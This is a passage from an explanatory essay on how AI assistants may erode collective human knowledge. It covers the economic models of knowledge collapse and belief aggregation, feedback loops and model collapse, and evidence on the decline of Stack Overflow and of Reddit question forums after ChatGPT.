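A community could protect itself by pooling what people learn more widely, which increases I in the model. The same effort then adds more to general knowledge, which gives people more reason to make an effort. In the model, wider pooling always improves welfare. In the example with an elasticity of 6 and an initial cut of 82%, general knowledge vanished. If twice as many people pooled what they learned, it would settle at about 2.9. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the centre that published the paper, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples of good pooling.

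The protection grows slowly, though. In very large communities, the AI accuracy that triggers collapse rises only with the logarithm of I. With an elasticity of 5, making the pool ten times as large raises that threshold by only about 0.9 units of AI precision. The result also depends on each person adding independent evidence.

The other remedy is garbling, which means adding random noise to the AI's advice. In the second table, a regulator who garbled the most accurate AI until its precision was 0.5 would raise the eventual success rate from 26% to 63%. But if the regulator did this when the AI was introduced, the first users would succeed 67% of the time instead of 93%.

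If knowledge has already fallen below the tipping point, limiting the AI's accuracy may not restore it. Suppose the elasticity is 6 and general knowledge has fallen to 0.5. Garbling the AI's advice until it cuts effort by only 80% would not reverse the decline, because the tipping point would still be about 0.7. Suspending the advice would lower the tipping point to 0.07, and knowledge would recover. The regulator could then allow the advice again, with a permanent limit on its accuracy.

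The MIT Stone Center summary calls this two-phase policy necessary in general, but in the paper the suspension is unnecessary if the community still has enough general knowledge. The paper also rates policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so the losses of people who live through the suspension don't affect a policy's rating, however long the suspension lasts.

### Does advice become useless without general knowledge?

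Mara's assistant rewrote the faulty line, and her program now reads dates correctly whether or not she understands the library. In the model, such help would be worthless to a community without general knowledge. That assumption suits advice that a person has to interpret, such as a probable diagnosis, more than it suits finished work. But Acemoglu and colleagues are concerned with agentic AI, which may both advise on a task and carry it out.

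General knowledge can collapse completely only under this assumption. If people gained even a little from solving their own cases without general knowledge, they would still make some effort after it fell to zero. That effort would add to the pool, so general knowledge could not stay at zero, though it could settle at a low level.

The basic model also assumes that the AI contributes no general knowledge because books, the web and personal contact had already pooled it well. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways. In one, a more accurate AI also improves pooling. General knowledge still falls towards zero as accuracy increases, unless pooling improves very quickly. With an elasticity of 2, each additional unit of AI precision would have to make pooling about 2.7 times as effective.

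In the other extension, AI-generated data adds a fixed amount to the pool in every period. According to the paper, this is most plausible where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. Knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, and even a small addition makes a large difference. With Σ² at 0.1, an addition of 0.5, a tenth of the original human contribution, would hold general knowledge at 2 even if people made no effort. General estimates would then still succeed 84% of the time. A more accurate AI still reduces effort, so general knowledge ends up lower than it would with the same data and less accurate advice.

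### People who live longer and have other motives

Everyone in the model lives for one period. People who lived longer would have another reason to learn, because they could use their skills later, but they could still ignore how their learning benefits others. In the separate model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026), people consider the future value of their abilities to themselves, but not how much everyone gains from a population that can check what AI produces, so they rely on AI too much. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a better AI helps people at each skill level, but it can reduce average welfare by leaving more of them at the low level.

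Everyone in the model also has the same motives. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real communities include experienced people whose main purpose is to pass on what they know. Robbins compares them to grandmothers in human evolution, who helped younger relatives survive after they had stopped having children. An AI that solves a novice's problem doesn't remove an older expert's reason to teach. A steady contribution from such experts would enter the equation the same way AI-generated data does, so even a small one would prevent complete collapse.

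This is a strong objection to the zero-knowledge outcome, but the experts' contribution may not be as steady as Robbins suggests. Experts teach partly to help apprentices and to build a reputation, and they may teach less if apprentices ask an AI instead. They also became experts by working through cases themselves, which the next generation may not do.

### Do people respond strongly enough?

An elasticity of 4 is very high. It means people cut their effort by 94% when the return to it halves. Experiments on paid work have usually found much weaker responses. For *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2021) hired 446 people to prepare mailings for charities and a grocery store. Raising the piece rate from nothing to 20 cents increased output by 12%, which they translate into an elasticity of 0.1. They cite earlier estimates of 0.03 and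 0.04.

Pay affected people's willingness to do extra work much more. In a second experiment, DellaVigna and colleagues asked people who had finished a two-hour data job to stay for up to another hour. They stayed an average of 2.5 minutes for no pay, 15.6 minutes for 25 cents a minute and 29.9 minutes for 50 cents a minute. Doubling the pay nearly doubled the time, which implies an elasticity of just under 1, although the one-hour limit may have lowered this estimate.

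Learning may differ from clerical work because the decision to hand a problem to an AI is often all or nothing. A programmer who would have spent two hours on a bug may spend none once the assistant is good enough. If many people reach that point around the same time, their total effort could fall steeply. Effort should fall less in professions with compulsory training, where the MIT Stone Center summary describes learning as "sticky".

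### What Kallel and El Louadi dispute

People on social media soon claimed the model proved that human knowledge would be destroyed. Kallel and El Louadi reply that it shows only what could happen under certain conditions, and that nobody has measured the most important one, the elasticity of effort. They expect this elasticity to vary widely between fields, so knowledge might collapse in some and not in others.

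They also argue that an AI can add to general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. It can also help people share what they learn. For example, a programmer might publish many more fixes if an assistant drafted a public explanation of each one. In the earlier example, if people halved their effort but each unit added twice as much to the pool, the contribution would still be 5 and knowledge would not fall.

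Another objection is that the model's two kinds of knowledge are fixed, so it leaves out new abilities that AI makes valuable, such as judging a machine's answers. Kallel and El Louadi add that people have raised similar alarms before, as when Socrates warns in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will make people forgetful. But they don't treat this history as decisive, because writing stored and transmitted people's reasoning, while an AI can do some of the reasoning for them.

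Finally, Kallel and El Louadi object to garbling because no company gains by making its own product worse, and a country that limited accuracy on its own would put its companies at a disadvantage. Rules for particular professions may be feasible, but they prefer to strengthen the institutions that pool and check human knowledge. That would help no matter what the elasticity turns out to be.

To measure people's response, they propose following teams or firms that receive AI assistants at different times and comparing changes in their public contributions, separating people who contribute less from those who stop altogether. This would measure how much contributions respond to AI, but the threshold of 4 applies to how much effort responds to its return. An estimate of 2 from such a study would therefore not show that a field was safe from collapse.

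Kallel and El Louadi also list findings that would count against the model. One would be that public contributions hold up where people use AI heavily, once researchers account for contributions that moved elsewhere. Others would be that people put the effort they save into different public work, or that AI adds as much general knowledge as it displaces.

They would also see it as evidence against the model if AI advice did not eventually get worse in the affected fields. But in the basic model, the AI's advice stays just as accurate throughout a collapse, while people lose the general knowledge they need to use it. The advice would get worse only if the AI depended on the knowledge people contribute.

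## What happens when the AI learns from the people it advises?

Real assistants, unlike the AI in the basic knowledge-collapse model, learn from what people write, and some of that writing now repeats what an assistant told them. An AI's early mistake could therefore end up in its later training data, where it would look like independent confirmation. Whether the mistake then grows or fades depends partly on how people pass beliefs to one another.

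### Averaging the beliefs of people you trust

In the DeGroot model, which Morris DeGroot published in 1974, everyone starts with a private estimate. In each round, they replace it with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they trust, sometimes including their own. The weights reflect how much they trust each person and never change. In symbols, p(t) = Tp(t − 1), where p is the list of everyone's beliefs and T is the matrix of weights.

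Suppose Ann trusts Bob and Carol equally, Bob listens only to Ann, and Carol listens only to Bob. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) shows that all three end up with the same belief, made up of 40% of Ann's first estimate, 40% of Bob's and 20% of Carol's. These percentages, which measure each person's influence, are unequal partly because people in this model don't correct for repetition. Ann hears Bob's estimate from Bob and again from Carol, and counts it both times.

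A large network can still reach the truth. If people's first estimates are independent and right on average, the final belief approaches the truth as the network grows, but only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, part of that person's error stays in everyone's belief.

When all trust is mutual and people divide their attention equally among their contacts, a person's influence equals their number of contacts divided by the total for everybody. Suppose each person has ten friends and also exchanges views with one celebrity, who listens to everyone equally. The celebrity then has about a twelfth of the influence, whether the society has a thousand members or a billion. Golub and Jackson prove that a small group can do the same damage if everyone else gives it, even indirectly, a share of attention that doesn't vanish as the society grows. They also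 find that how quickly people agree is unrelated to whether they are right.

### Adding an AI to the network

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI aggregator to this model. The AI averages people's beliefs, and people include its output in their own averages. Four quantities describe the result:

- **Training weights (α)** are the shares that different people's beliefs have in the AI's training data. Someone who writes a lot online may have a large one.
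- **Reliance (β)** is the weight a person gives the AI's output. The remaining 1 − β goes to the people they trust.
- **Persistence (ρ)** is the weight the AI keeps on its own previous output when it updates, so a high ρ means slow updating.
- **The learning gap** is the distance between the group's final belief and the plain average of everyone's first estimates, which is the best way to pool equally reliable signals.

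Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol estimate that a building job will take 130, 100 and 70 days. Each trusts all three equally, including themselves, so without an AI they would agree on 100 days after one round. Now suppose β and ρ are both 0.5, and the training weights are 0.6 for Ann and 0.2 each for Bob and Carol.

1. The AI starts at 0.6 × 130 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 112, while the three people average their estimates and reach 100.
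2. Each person then averages 100 with the AI's 112 and gets 106. The AI averages its own 112 with their 100 and also gets 106.
3. Everyone now agrees, so nothing changes after that.

The learning gap is 6 days. Ann's share in the final belief is about 0.47, and Bob and Carol have about 0.27 each, instead of a third each for all three. The harm is modest for a group this small, because the variance of the final error rises by only 8%. But if one person in a group of a thousand had a training weight of 0.6, that person would have 30% of the influence, and the group would fail Golub and Jackson's condition. With equal training weights, the AI would do no harm in either group.

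### Why fast updating is risky

Slower updating doesn't always help. If ρ were 0.9 in the example, the final belief would be 110 days instead of 106, because a slow AI stays closer to its first output, which gave Ann too much weight. The choice of training weights therefore matters more when the AI updates slowly.

Acemoglu and colleagues study that choice in a society with a majority and a minority, where people are more likely to listen to members of their own group. Suppose the majority makes up two-thirds of the population, and links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups. Without an AI, the majority ends up with 75.9% of the influence instead of its fair share of 66.7%, because its members mostly hear one another.

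An AI could correct this. The next table shows the majority's influence when the training weights match the population. One group has a reliance of 0.9 and the other 0.1.

| Who relies on the AI | Fast AI (ρ = 0.1) | Slow AI (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the minority | 78.4% | 71.2% |
| Mostly the majority | 62.7% | 65.6% |

When mainly the minority uses the AI, its members replace much of what they believed with the AI's output, while the majority's beliefs keep circulating. A fast AI soon learns from these altered beliefs, and the majority's influence ends up further from its fair share than with no AI. A slow AI stays closer to what people believed before they influenced one another, so it helps in both cases.

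The fast AI's designer could reduce the majority's training weight to 0.5. The majority's influence would then fall to 71.1% if the minority were the AI's main users. But if the majority were the main users, its influence would fall to 52.4%, which is further from its fair share than with no AI. A weight of 0.6 would help slightly in both cases. If one group relied on the AI almost completely and the other hardly at all, no single weight would help in both cases.

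The paper's main theorem generalises this. If ρ is above some threshold, there is a range of training weights that improves learning across every pattern of reliance and a wide range of segregation, but no such range exists below the threshold. The proof shows that the threshold is at least 0.5, so there is never such a range when the AI gives new data more than half the weight in each update.

This test is demanding, though. With a two-thirds majority, the theorem applies only to societies in which links within a group are more than 40 times as likely as links between groups, although Acemoglu and colleagues say their result doesn't need so much segregation. They also prove that for any single, known pattern of links and reliance, some training weights avoid making learning worse, however fast the AI updates, so the danger comes from not knowing the pattern.

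The model also leaves out the main advantage of fast updating, which is keeping up with changes in the world. Nobody in the model learns anything new after the start, so a slow AI can't go out of date. After the update that broke Mara's program, a slow AI might have kept recommending code that relied on the old default.

Unequal influence matters more when the groups differ more. In this two-group model, the learning gap equals the majority's excess influence multiplied by the difference between the groups' average first estimates. If both groups are large and their members' errors are independent, both averages are close to the truth, and nine points of excess influence produce almost no learning gap. The gap is larger when members of a group share the same mistakes, or when a small group knows something that the large one doesn't.

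### Favouring the majority or the minority

Majorities usually write more, so an AI's training data may overrepresent them. A designer could compensate by giving the minority extra weight. The table shows the majority's influence under each approach when everyone's reliance is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5. The majority's fair share is still 66.7%.

| Links within a group, compared with links between groups | No AI | 90% of training weight on the majority | 40% of training weight on the majority |
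|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 66.7% | 70.6% | 62.2% |
| 5 times as likely | 75.9% | 79.9% | 65.6% |
| 50 times as likely | 79.5% | 87.1% | 51.1% |

Favouring the majority always makes learning worse here, and the harm grows with segregation. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this happens whenever the majority's training weight is high enough, which means above 80% for a two-thirds majority.

Giving the minority extra weight helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. When the groups mix freely, there is no imbalance to correct, so the extra weight creates one. When they hardly talk to each other, the AI becomes the main link between them and the final belief depends mostly on its training weights, so a correction that suits a moderately divided society is much too strong.

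### One AI for everything, or one for each topic

Before AI, many aggregators were local. A fishing town's newspaper collected what people there knew about fish, and a farming town's newspaper did the same for crops. Acemoglu and colleagues compare local aggregators with a single global one that uses the same training weights for every topic.

Suppose the fishing town has two-thirds of the people, each town knows only about its own trade, and links within a town are five times as likely as links between towns. Each town has a reliance of 0.5 on its own local aggregator and 0.2 on the other town's, while everyone has a reliance of 0.5 on the global aggregator, whose training weights match the population. With ρ at 0.5, the next table gives the learning gap for each topic, where 0 means everyone learns everything the informed town knew and 1 means nobody learns any of it.

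| | Fishing | Farming |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| One global aggregator | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Two local aggregators | 0.08 | 0.28 |

With the global aggregator, the fishing town has 69% of the influence on both topics. That helps with fishing but spreads the town's ignorance of farming. The two gaps always add up to 1, so any change in training weights that helps one topic hurts the other by the same amount. With local aggregators, the gaps add up to less than 1, so replacing them with a global one must make learning worse on at least one topic. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that local aggregators improve learning on every topic compared with having no aggregator, if each town relies on its own aggregator more than the other town does.

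However, the model treats ignorance as a belief of zero, which other people average in like any other belief. If farmers could say they knew nothing about fish, much of the problem would disappear. The result also depends on the global AI having to give each person the same weight on every topic. One company's assistant could avoid the loss by learning mostly from fishermen about fish and from farmers about crops, which in the model's terms would make it two local aggregators.

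### An AI that exaggerates a human bias

Some AI systems can produce larger errors than the ones they learned from, which an aggregator that only averages beliefs can't do. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

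The system exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy as well as biased. The answers were right only 63% of the time, so leaning towards "sad" helped the system predict them. When the researchers trained the system on correct answers with the same small bias added, it reproduced the bias without enlarging it. When they trained it on random answers with that bias, it classified every set as sad.

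New participants then judged each set of faces before seeing the system's answer. Their initial answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they used the system and 61.4% in the last block of trials with it. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. The researchers stopped after one turn of the loop, without retraining the system on the new participants' answers. They also note that an accurate AI improves people's judgements.

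*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models what could happen if the loop continued. In each period, people pass errors to one another, the AI retrains on their average error, and people catch some fraction of the errors. Suppose sharing enlarges errors by 20% each time and people get 30% of their information from the AI. In the model's basic equations, errors then fade only if people catch more than about 12% of them per period. Otherwise, even a tiny error keeps growing. The equations are an approximation for small errors, so they can show when errors start to grow but not how large they would become.

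### Could a group lock in a false belief?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that such a loop could make a false belief permanent. In the paper's mathematical model, people keep receiving new evidence, which should eventually correct any mistake. Each person also tells the AI what they believe, and the AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat this report as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence again and again.

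If N − 1 people use one AI, the outcome depends on (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means taking a stated belief at full strength, and 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as precise as claimed. Each round trip through the AI multiplies the weight of old evidence by this product. If the product is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and everyone reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the repeated evidence gains weight, so the earliest evidence outweighs everything that arrives later and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

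With 100 users, trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough for lock-in. The threshold falls as the number of users grows, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group, so a popular assistant would not necessarily cause lock-in. The model also assumes that nobody notices the repetition, and it leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns without human help.

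The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 artificial users played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The users held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority" played by the same model. They believed it was an expert, but it had only summarised their own opinions. After 200 rounds, opinions on all four subjects had gathered near one end of the scale.

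This shows how a group might converge without new evidence, but not whether people would. The users were copies of one model, received no outside information and had instructions about how much to trust the authority. Groups that include people may behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a story-revision experiment in which AI-only networks lost diversity, while mixed networks of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

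### What people typed into ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They arranged the ideas in these conversations into a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches, and measured how far apart the ideas in users' messages were. Their main measure covered only ideas about morality, politics or religion.

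On that measure, diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. With all subjects included, it fell in both groups.

They also tested whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model, as it might if the new version had learned from what earlier users said. On the main measure, it did at all three switches they could study. Other measures mostly showed the same, though one showed the opposite at one switch. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

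Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why diversity dropped. Something else may have changed around the same three dates. The data show what people typed, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for work will raise fewer moral questions without changing their mind about any of them. Since the study didn't measure accuracy, it provides no direct evidence that people locked in false beliefs.

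### Training AI on its own output

AI models can also lose information by learning from text that earlier models wrote, even if people's beliefs stay the same. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this "model collapse". Rare things disappear first. If one sentence in a thousand mentions an unusual problem, a random sample of a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on that sample can't pass the problem on, so every later model misses it too.

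Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate an equally large set of text, trained the next version on that text, and repeated the process. Later versions predicted real articles less well and began to produce sentences the original model would never have produced. By the fifth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round of training, performance declined only slightly.

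Developers can keep human text in the training data each time they train a model. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 result that keeping real data alongside the accumulating generated data can stop errors from growing indefinitely. An average score may still hide losses in particular skills. In the 2026 paper's own tests, training on generated data improved what a model already did well but weakened skills it had barely learned.

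Researchers now largely agree that human data helps, but they disagree about how much is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable for models trained only on generated data and recommends keeping a high proportion of real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1% of generated data can stop a model from improving further, a milder failure than getting steadily worse, and concludes that careful accumulation can avoid catastrophe. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) prove new guarantees about how much human data is needed but describe the exact minimum as an open question. They also note that developers already routinely train models on generated data because they have used up the best human text.

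Keeping only human text doesn't solve the problem if its writers got their beliefs from an AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that developers can keep a collection of text clean by filtering out generated passages or paying people to write more, but that neither step makes the writers' judgements independent again. If Mara explains her assistant's fix in her own words on a forum, a filter will correctly classify her post as human writing, but the post adds no independent evidence that the fix is right. Text from before 2022 avoids this problem, but it can't describe a default that changed last week.

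## What happened to public question-and-answer forums after ChatGPT?

A programmer with a question about a default that changed last week would once have tried Stack Overflow. People posted about 207,000 questions there in March 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026.

Stack Overflow opened to the public in September 2008. Before then, the blog post *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* recalls, a programmer's search often led to Experts Exchange, which charged $20 a month to read answers that other programmers had written for free. Free forums listed replies in the order they arrived, so the one that worked might be on page five. Stack Overflow put the answers with the most votes first and organised questions by tags, such as the name of a programming language. Moderators closed duplicate questions and those that fell below the site's standards.

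### Counting the questions

Anyone can count Stack Overflow's questions with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the site's database. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* reports a count from August 2026.

| Year | New questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | 182,000 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | 156,000 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 155,000 |
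| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,000 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 66,000 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,100 |
| 2026, to July | 12,322 | 1,800 |

The decline has accelerated since ChatGPT's release, with falls of 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. The most recent figure comes from an AI-written blog, where *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026) reported on 29 October that the monthly count had dropped below 1,000. If that count was for October, it was missing the last few days of the month.

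The strangest published figures come from counting unfinished months. On 5 January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) reported that monthly questions had fallen to about 300. Stack Overflow received 2,910 questions over the whole of January, or 94 a day, so 300 was about three days' worth. Poleg avoids this problem in *Questions Humans Still Ask* by counting only complete months.

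Deleted posts cause smaller differences. The Data Explorer counts only questions that are still on the site, and moderators and authors keep removing them. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862 questions for December 2025, down 78% in a year. By August 2026, the count for that December had dropped to 3,314, which makes the fall 81.5%. The count for the peak month, March 2014, has also dropped, from 209,224 in Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026), which uses data that end in 2022, to 207,204 in August 2026. Older months have had longer to lose posts, so the true fall from the peak is probably slightly more than the 99.3% that the current figures give.

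### Stack Overflow against four other sites

These counts can't show how much of the decline ChatGPT caused, because the site was already shrinking before ChatGPT was released. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less reason or less opportunity to switch to ChatGPT.

Two of the sites were for mathematics: Mathematics Stack Exchange, for university-level questions, and MathOverflow, for researchers. The free version of ChatGPT was then poor at maths, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams. The other two, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, were for programming. ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China, although some people there reached it by disguising their location.

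The researchers counted weekly posts, meaning questions and answers together, from January 2022 to May 2023. They then fitted a difference-in-differences equation:

log(Postsₚₜ) = αₚ + λₜ + β × Treatedₚₜ + εₚₜ

Here p is the site and t is the week. The term αₚ accounts for some sites always being busier than others, and λₜ accounts for weeks that are quiet on every site, such as holidays. Treatedₚₜ is 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much Stack Overflow's activity changed relative to the other sites after the release. The error term εₚₜ is the variation the other terms don't explain.

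The estimate of β was −0.163. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means Stack Overflow had e^(−0.163), or 85%, of the posts it would have had if its posting had followed the same trend as the other sites, an average fall of 15% over the six months. The fall grew as more people took up ChatGPT and had levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023. Stack Overflow's raw count of weekly posts fell by a third, from about 60,000 to 40,000.

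The standard error of the average fall is consistent with anything from about 5% to 24%. For questions alone, the estimated fall was 10%, and chance could more easily have produced it. The main result held up in checks that extended the data back to 2019, allowed each site its own long-term trend, or left out the Russian and Chinese sites.

Posts about widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript fell most. The comparison sites use different tags, so this estimate compares each language only with its own earlier trend. Across 69 languages, those with more projects on GitHub, where programmers share code, tended to lose more posts (a correlation of −0.45). ChatGPT was trained partly on GitHub code, so it was probably best at these languages.

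### Is 25% a lower bound?

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their estimate of a 25% fall in Stack Overflow posts a lower bound, mainly because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. If it cut posts by 30% on Stack Overflow and 7% on the comparison sites, the ratio of the remaining shares would be 0.70/0.93, or about 0.75, so the estimated fall would be only 25%.

Posts that people wrote with ChatGPT could also have hidden some of the fall in human posting, though Stack Overflow effectively banned such posts within a week of the release. Weekly posts kept falling after the study's main data ended, to about 30,000 by May 2024. The researchers did not extend their comparison to that date. By then, people in Russia and China could use models at least as good as the original ChatGPT, and models had become much better at maths, so the four comparison sites no longer showed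 what would have happened without AI.

However, 25% is a lower bound only if nothing else reduced activity on Stack Overflow relative to the other sites in the same months. The estimate could also be too high by chance.

### Reddit kept its questions

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a fall at Stack Overflow, using different comparisons. They combined traffic figures from other large websites into a series that had closely matched Stack Overflow's before ChatGPT, and used it to predict Stack Overflow's traffic without ChatGPT. Actual traffic was about 12% lower than predicted, or roughly a million fewer visitors a day.

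Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that the number of questions fell by roughly 20% within 15 weeks of ChatGPT's release. They compared questions under the 50 most popular tags in the months around the release with those in the same months a year earlier. A steady decline would appear in both years and cancel out, but a decline that was already speeding up would not.

When Burtch and colleagues did the same for Reddit communities on the same programming topics, they found no decline. They credit Reddit's "social fabric", meaning that people go there partly for one another's company, which a chatbot is less able to replace. That is plausible, but Stack Overflow also had stricter rules than Reddit, so someone who feared that moderators would close a question had an extra reason to ask a chatbot.

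Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, looked beyond programming, comparing 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law, tax and car repair, with 90 hobby communities, where people mostly share projects and photos. From the six months starting in December 2021 to the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones (95% confidence interval: −3.4% to about +14%). Gao and Hahn had earlier found a fall of 8.3% in 17 Reddit advice communities, which is outside that interval.

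Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. Posts in six communities for casual curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, had already been falling by about 18% a year for at least five years before ChatGPT's release. Their 18% fall relative to the hobby communities after the release therefore may not mean that people were taking their questions to a chatbot.

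The advice communities had not declined by 2024 and 2025 either, and their posts were up 24% on 2021 and 2022, relative to the hobby communities. Google had meanwhile signed a licensing deal with Reddit and changed how its search results worked, so the rise may have had little to do with chatbots. AI-written posts could have concealed a loss of human ones, but tests with AI-text detectors suggested that the AI-written share grew only two or three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby communities. Only a few of the 26 communities are about programming, so a fall in those might not show in the total.

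Ibrahim and Zaki argue that earlier studies may have mistaken long-term drift for an effect of AI. They point out that the estimates vary widely, even within one project: Xue and colleagues first estimated the fall at Stack Overflow as 2.6%, and later as 14% on average. But Ibrahim and Zaki did not test Stack Overflow themselves, and they accept that it may have responded differently from Reddit. Their objection is weaker against a comparison that allowed each site its own trend.

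Some sites on the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow, have since banned AI-written content. According to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026), more people asked questions on sites outside science and technology after the bans, but the bans had no significant effect on the technical sites.

### What else could have emptied Stack Overflow?

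Stack Overflow's decline began before ChatGPT, though accounts differ on when. Gergely's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* dates it from June 2020, after a brief surge early in the pandemic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates it from about 2014. Between 2020 and 2022, questions fell by about 15% a year. At that rate, people would have asked about 820,000 questions in 2025, but they asked only 109,000. Annual questions fell by 1.2 million between 2022 and 2025, and the earlier trend would account for about 520,000 of that drop.

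Strict moderation probably contributed to that trend. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation. In 2018, a company executive wrote that too many people found the site hostile or elitist. But newcomers had faced this treatment for years before November 2022, so it can't easily explain a sharp fall in the following months. Three of the four comparison sites belong to the same network, so any network-wide change would have affected them too. Harsh treatment may instead explain why people left so readily once they had somewhere else to ask.

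A moderators' strike in June and July 2023, over an order to stop flagging AI-written posts, may have added to the decline. It can't have caused the 25% fall, because the data behind that estimate stop at the end of May.

Closing duplicate questions can directly explain little of the fall in posts, because duplicates made up only about 3% of posts, according to an estimate that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite. Fear of having a question closed could have deterred many more people, but nobody has counted the questions that went unposted for that reason.

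Another possible explanation is that the site had already answered most of the easy questions. With 24 million questions to search, a programmer often doesn't need to ask a new one. This could explain much of the slow decline, but the number of readers should then have stayed fairly steady, and Burtch and colleagues found that visits also fell. Mathematics Stack Exchange, with 3.5 million posts, had also had time to answer most of its easy questions.

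Programmers also had other places to get help. Gergely writes that around 2020 they began joining Discord and Telegram groups, where asking questions was more relaxed, and one of his readers suggests that younger programmers preferred video. Neither gives figures. A gradual move to chat groups would not produce a sudden drop within months of ChatGPT's release. But if English-speaking programmers had moved suddenly that winter, the comparison sites would not have shown it. Larger falls in activity for popular programming languages wouldn't rule out such a move either, since those languages probably have the busiest chat groups.

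ChatGPT is the best explanation for most of the extra fall in the first six months. Nobody has a comparably good estimate for the much larger losses since then, but AI is probably the main cause of those too. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions. But a forum's decline can also drive more people away, because a question is less likely to get a good answer when fewer experts see it.

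### Fewer posts, and how much less knowledge?

Posting was always a small part of how people used these sites. Willison (2019) quotes figures showing that about 125,000 people a month wrote answers across the Stack Exchange network in 2019, when it had over 100 million monthly visitors. The old answers are still available. The questions added in 2025 make up less than half a percent of Stack Overflow's total, so even ten times as many would have made the archive only slightly larger.

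Stack Overflow's head of community makes a similar point in the company's defence. Quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), he or she says that people who predict the site's death are confusing a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. This is a fair reply where the old answers still work, but it doesn't help Mara with a library that changed last week. In July 2026, the site received about 47 questions a day across all languages and tools, so there is a good chance that nobody had posted hers.

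In 2023, Stack Overflow expected AI to reduce beginners' questions but also to create a surge of new problems for people to ask about. If that surge came, it did not reach the public site. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) found that the remaining questions became harder, but we can't infer from this how many hard problems people now solve in private.

To find out how many solutions still become public, researchers would have to track problems instead of forum posts. They could list software updates that broke people's programs, from before and after ChatGPT's release, and record how long a correct fix took to appear on any public page, including a library's own documentation.

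## Which questions and contributors left the forums?

Duplicates were too rare on Stack Overflow to explain the fall in posts, so most of the missing questions must have been new to the site, at least in their details. They could still have been routine, so researchers have tried to measure how difficult, novel and useful they were.

### Harder questions, but fewer of them

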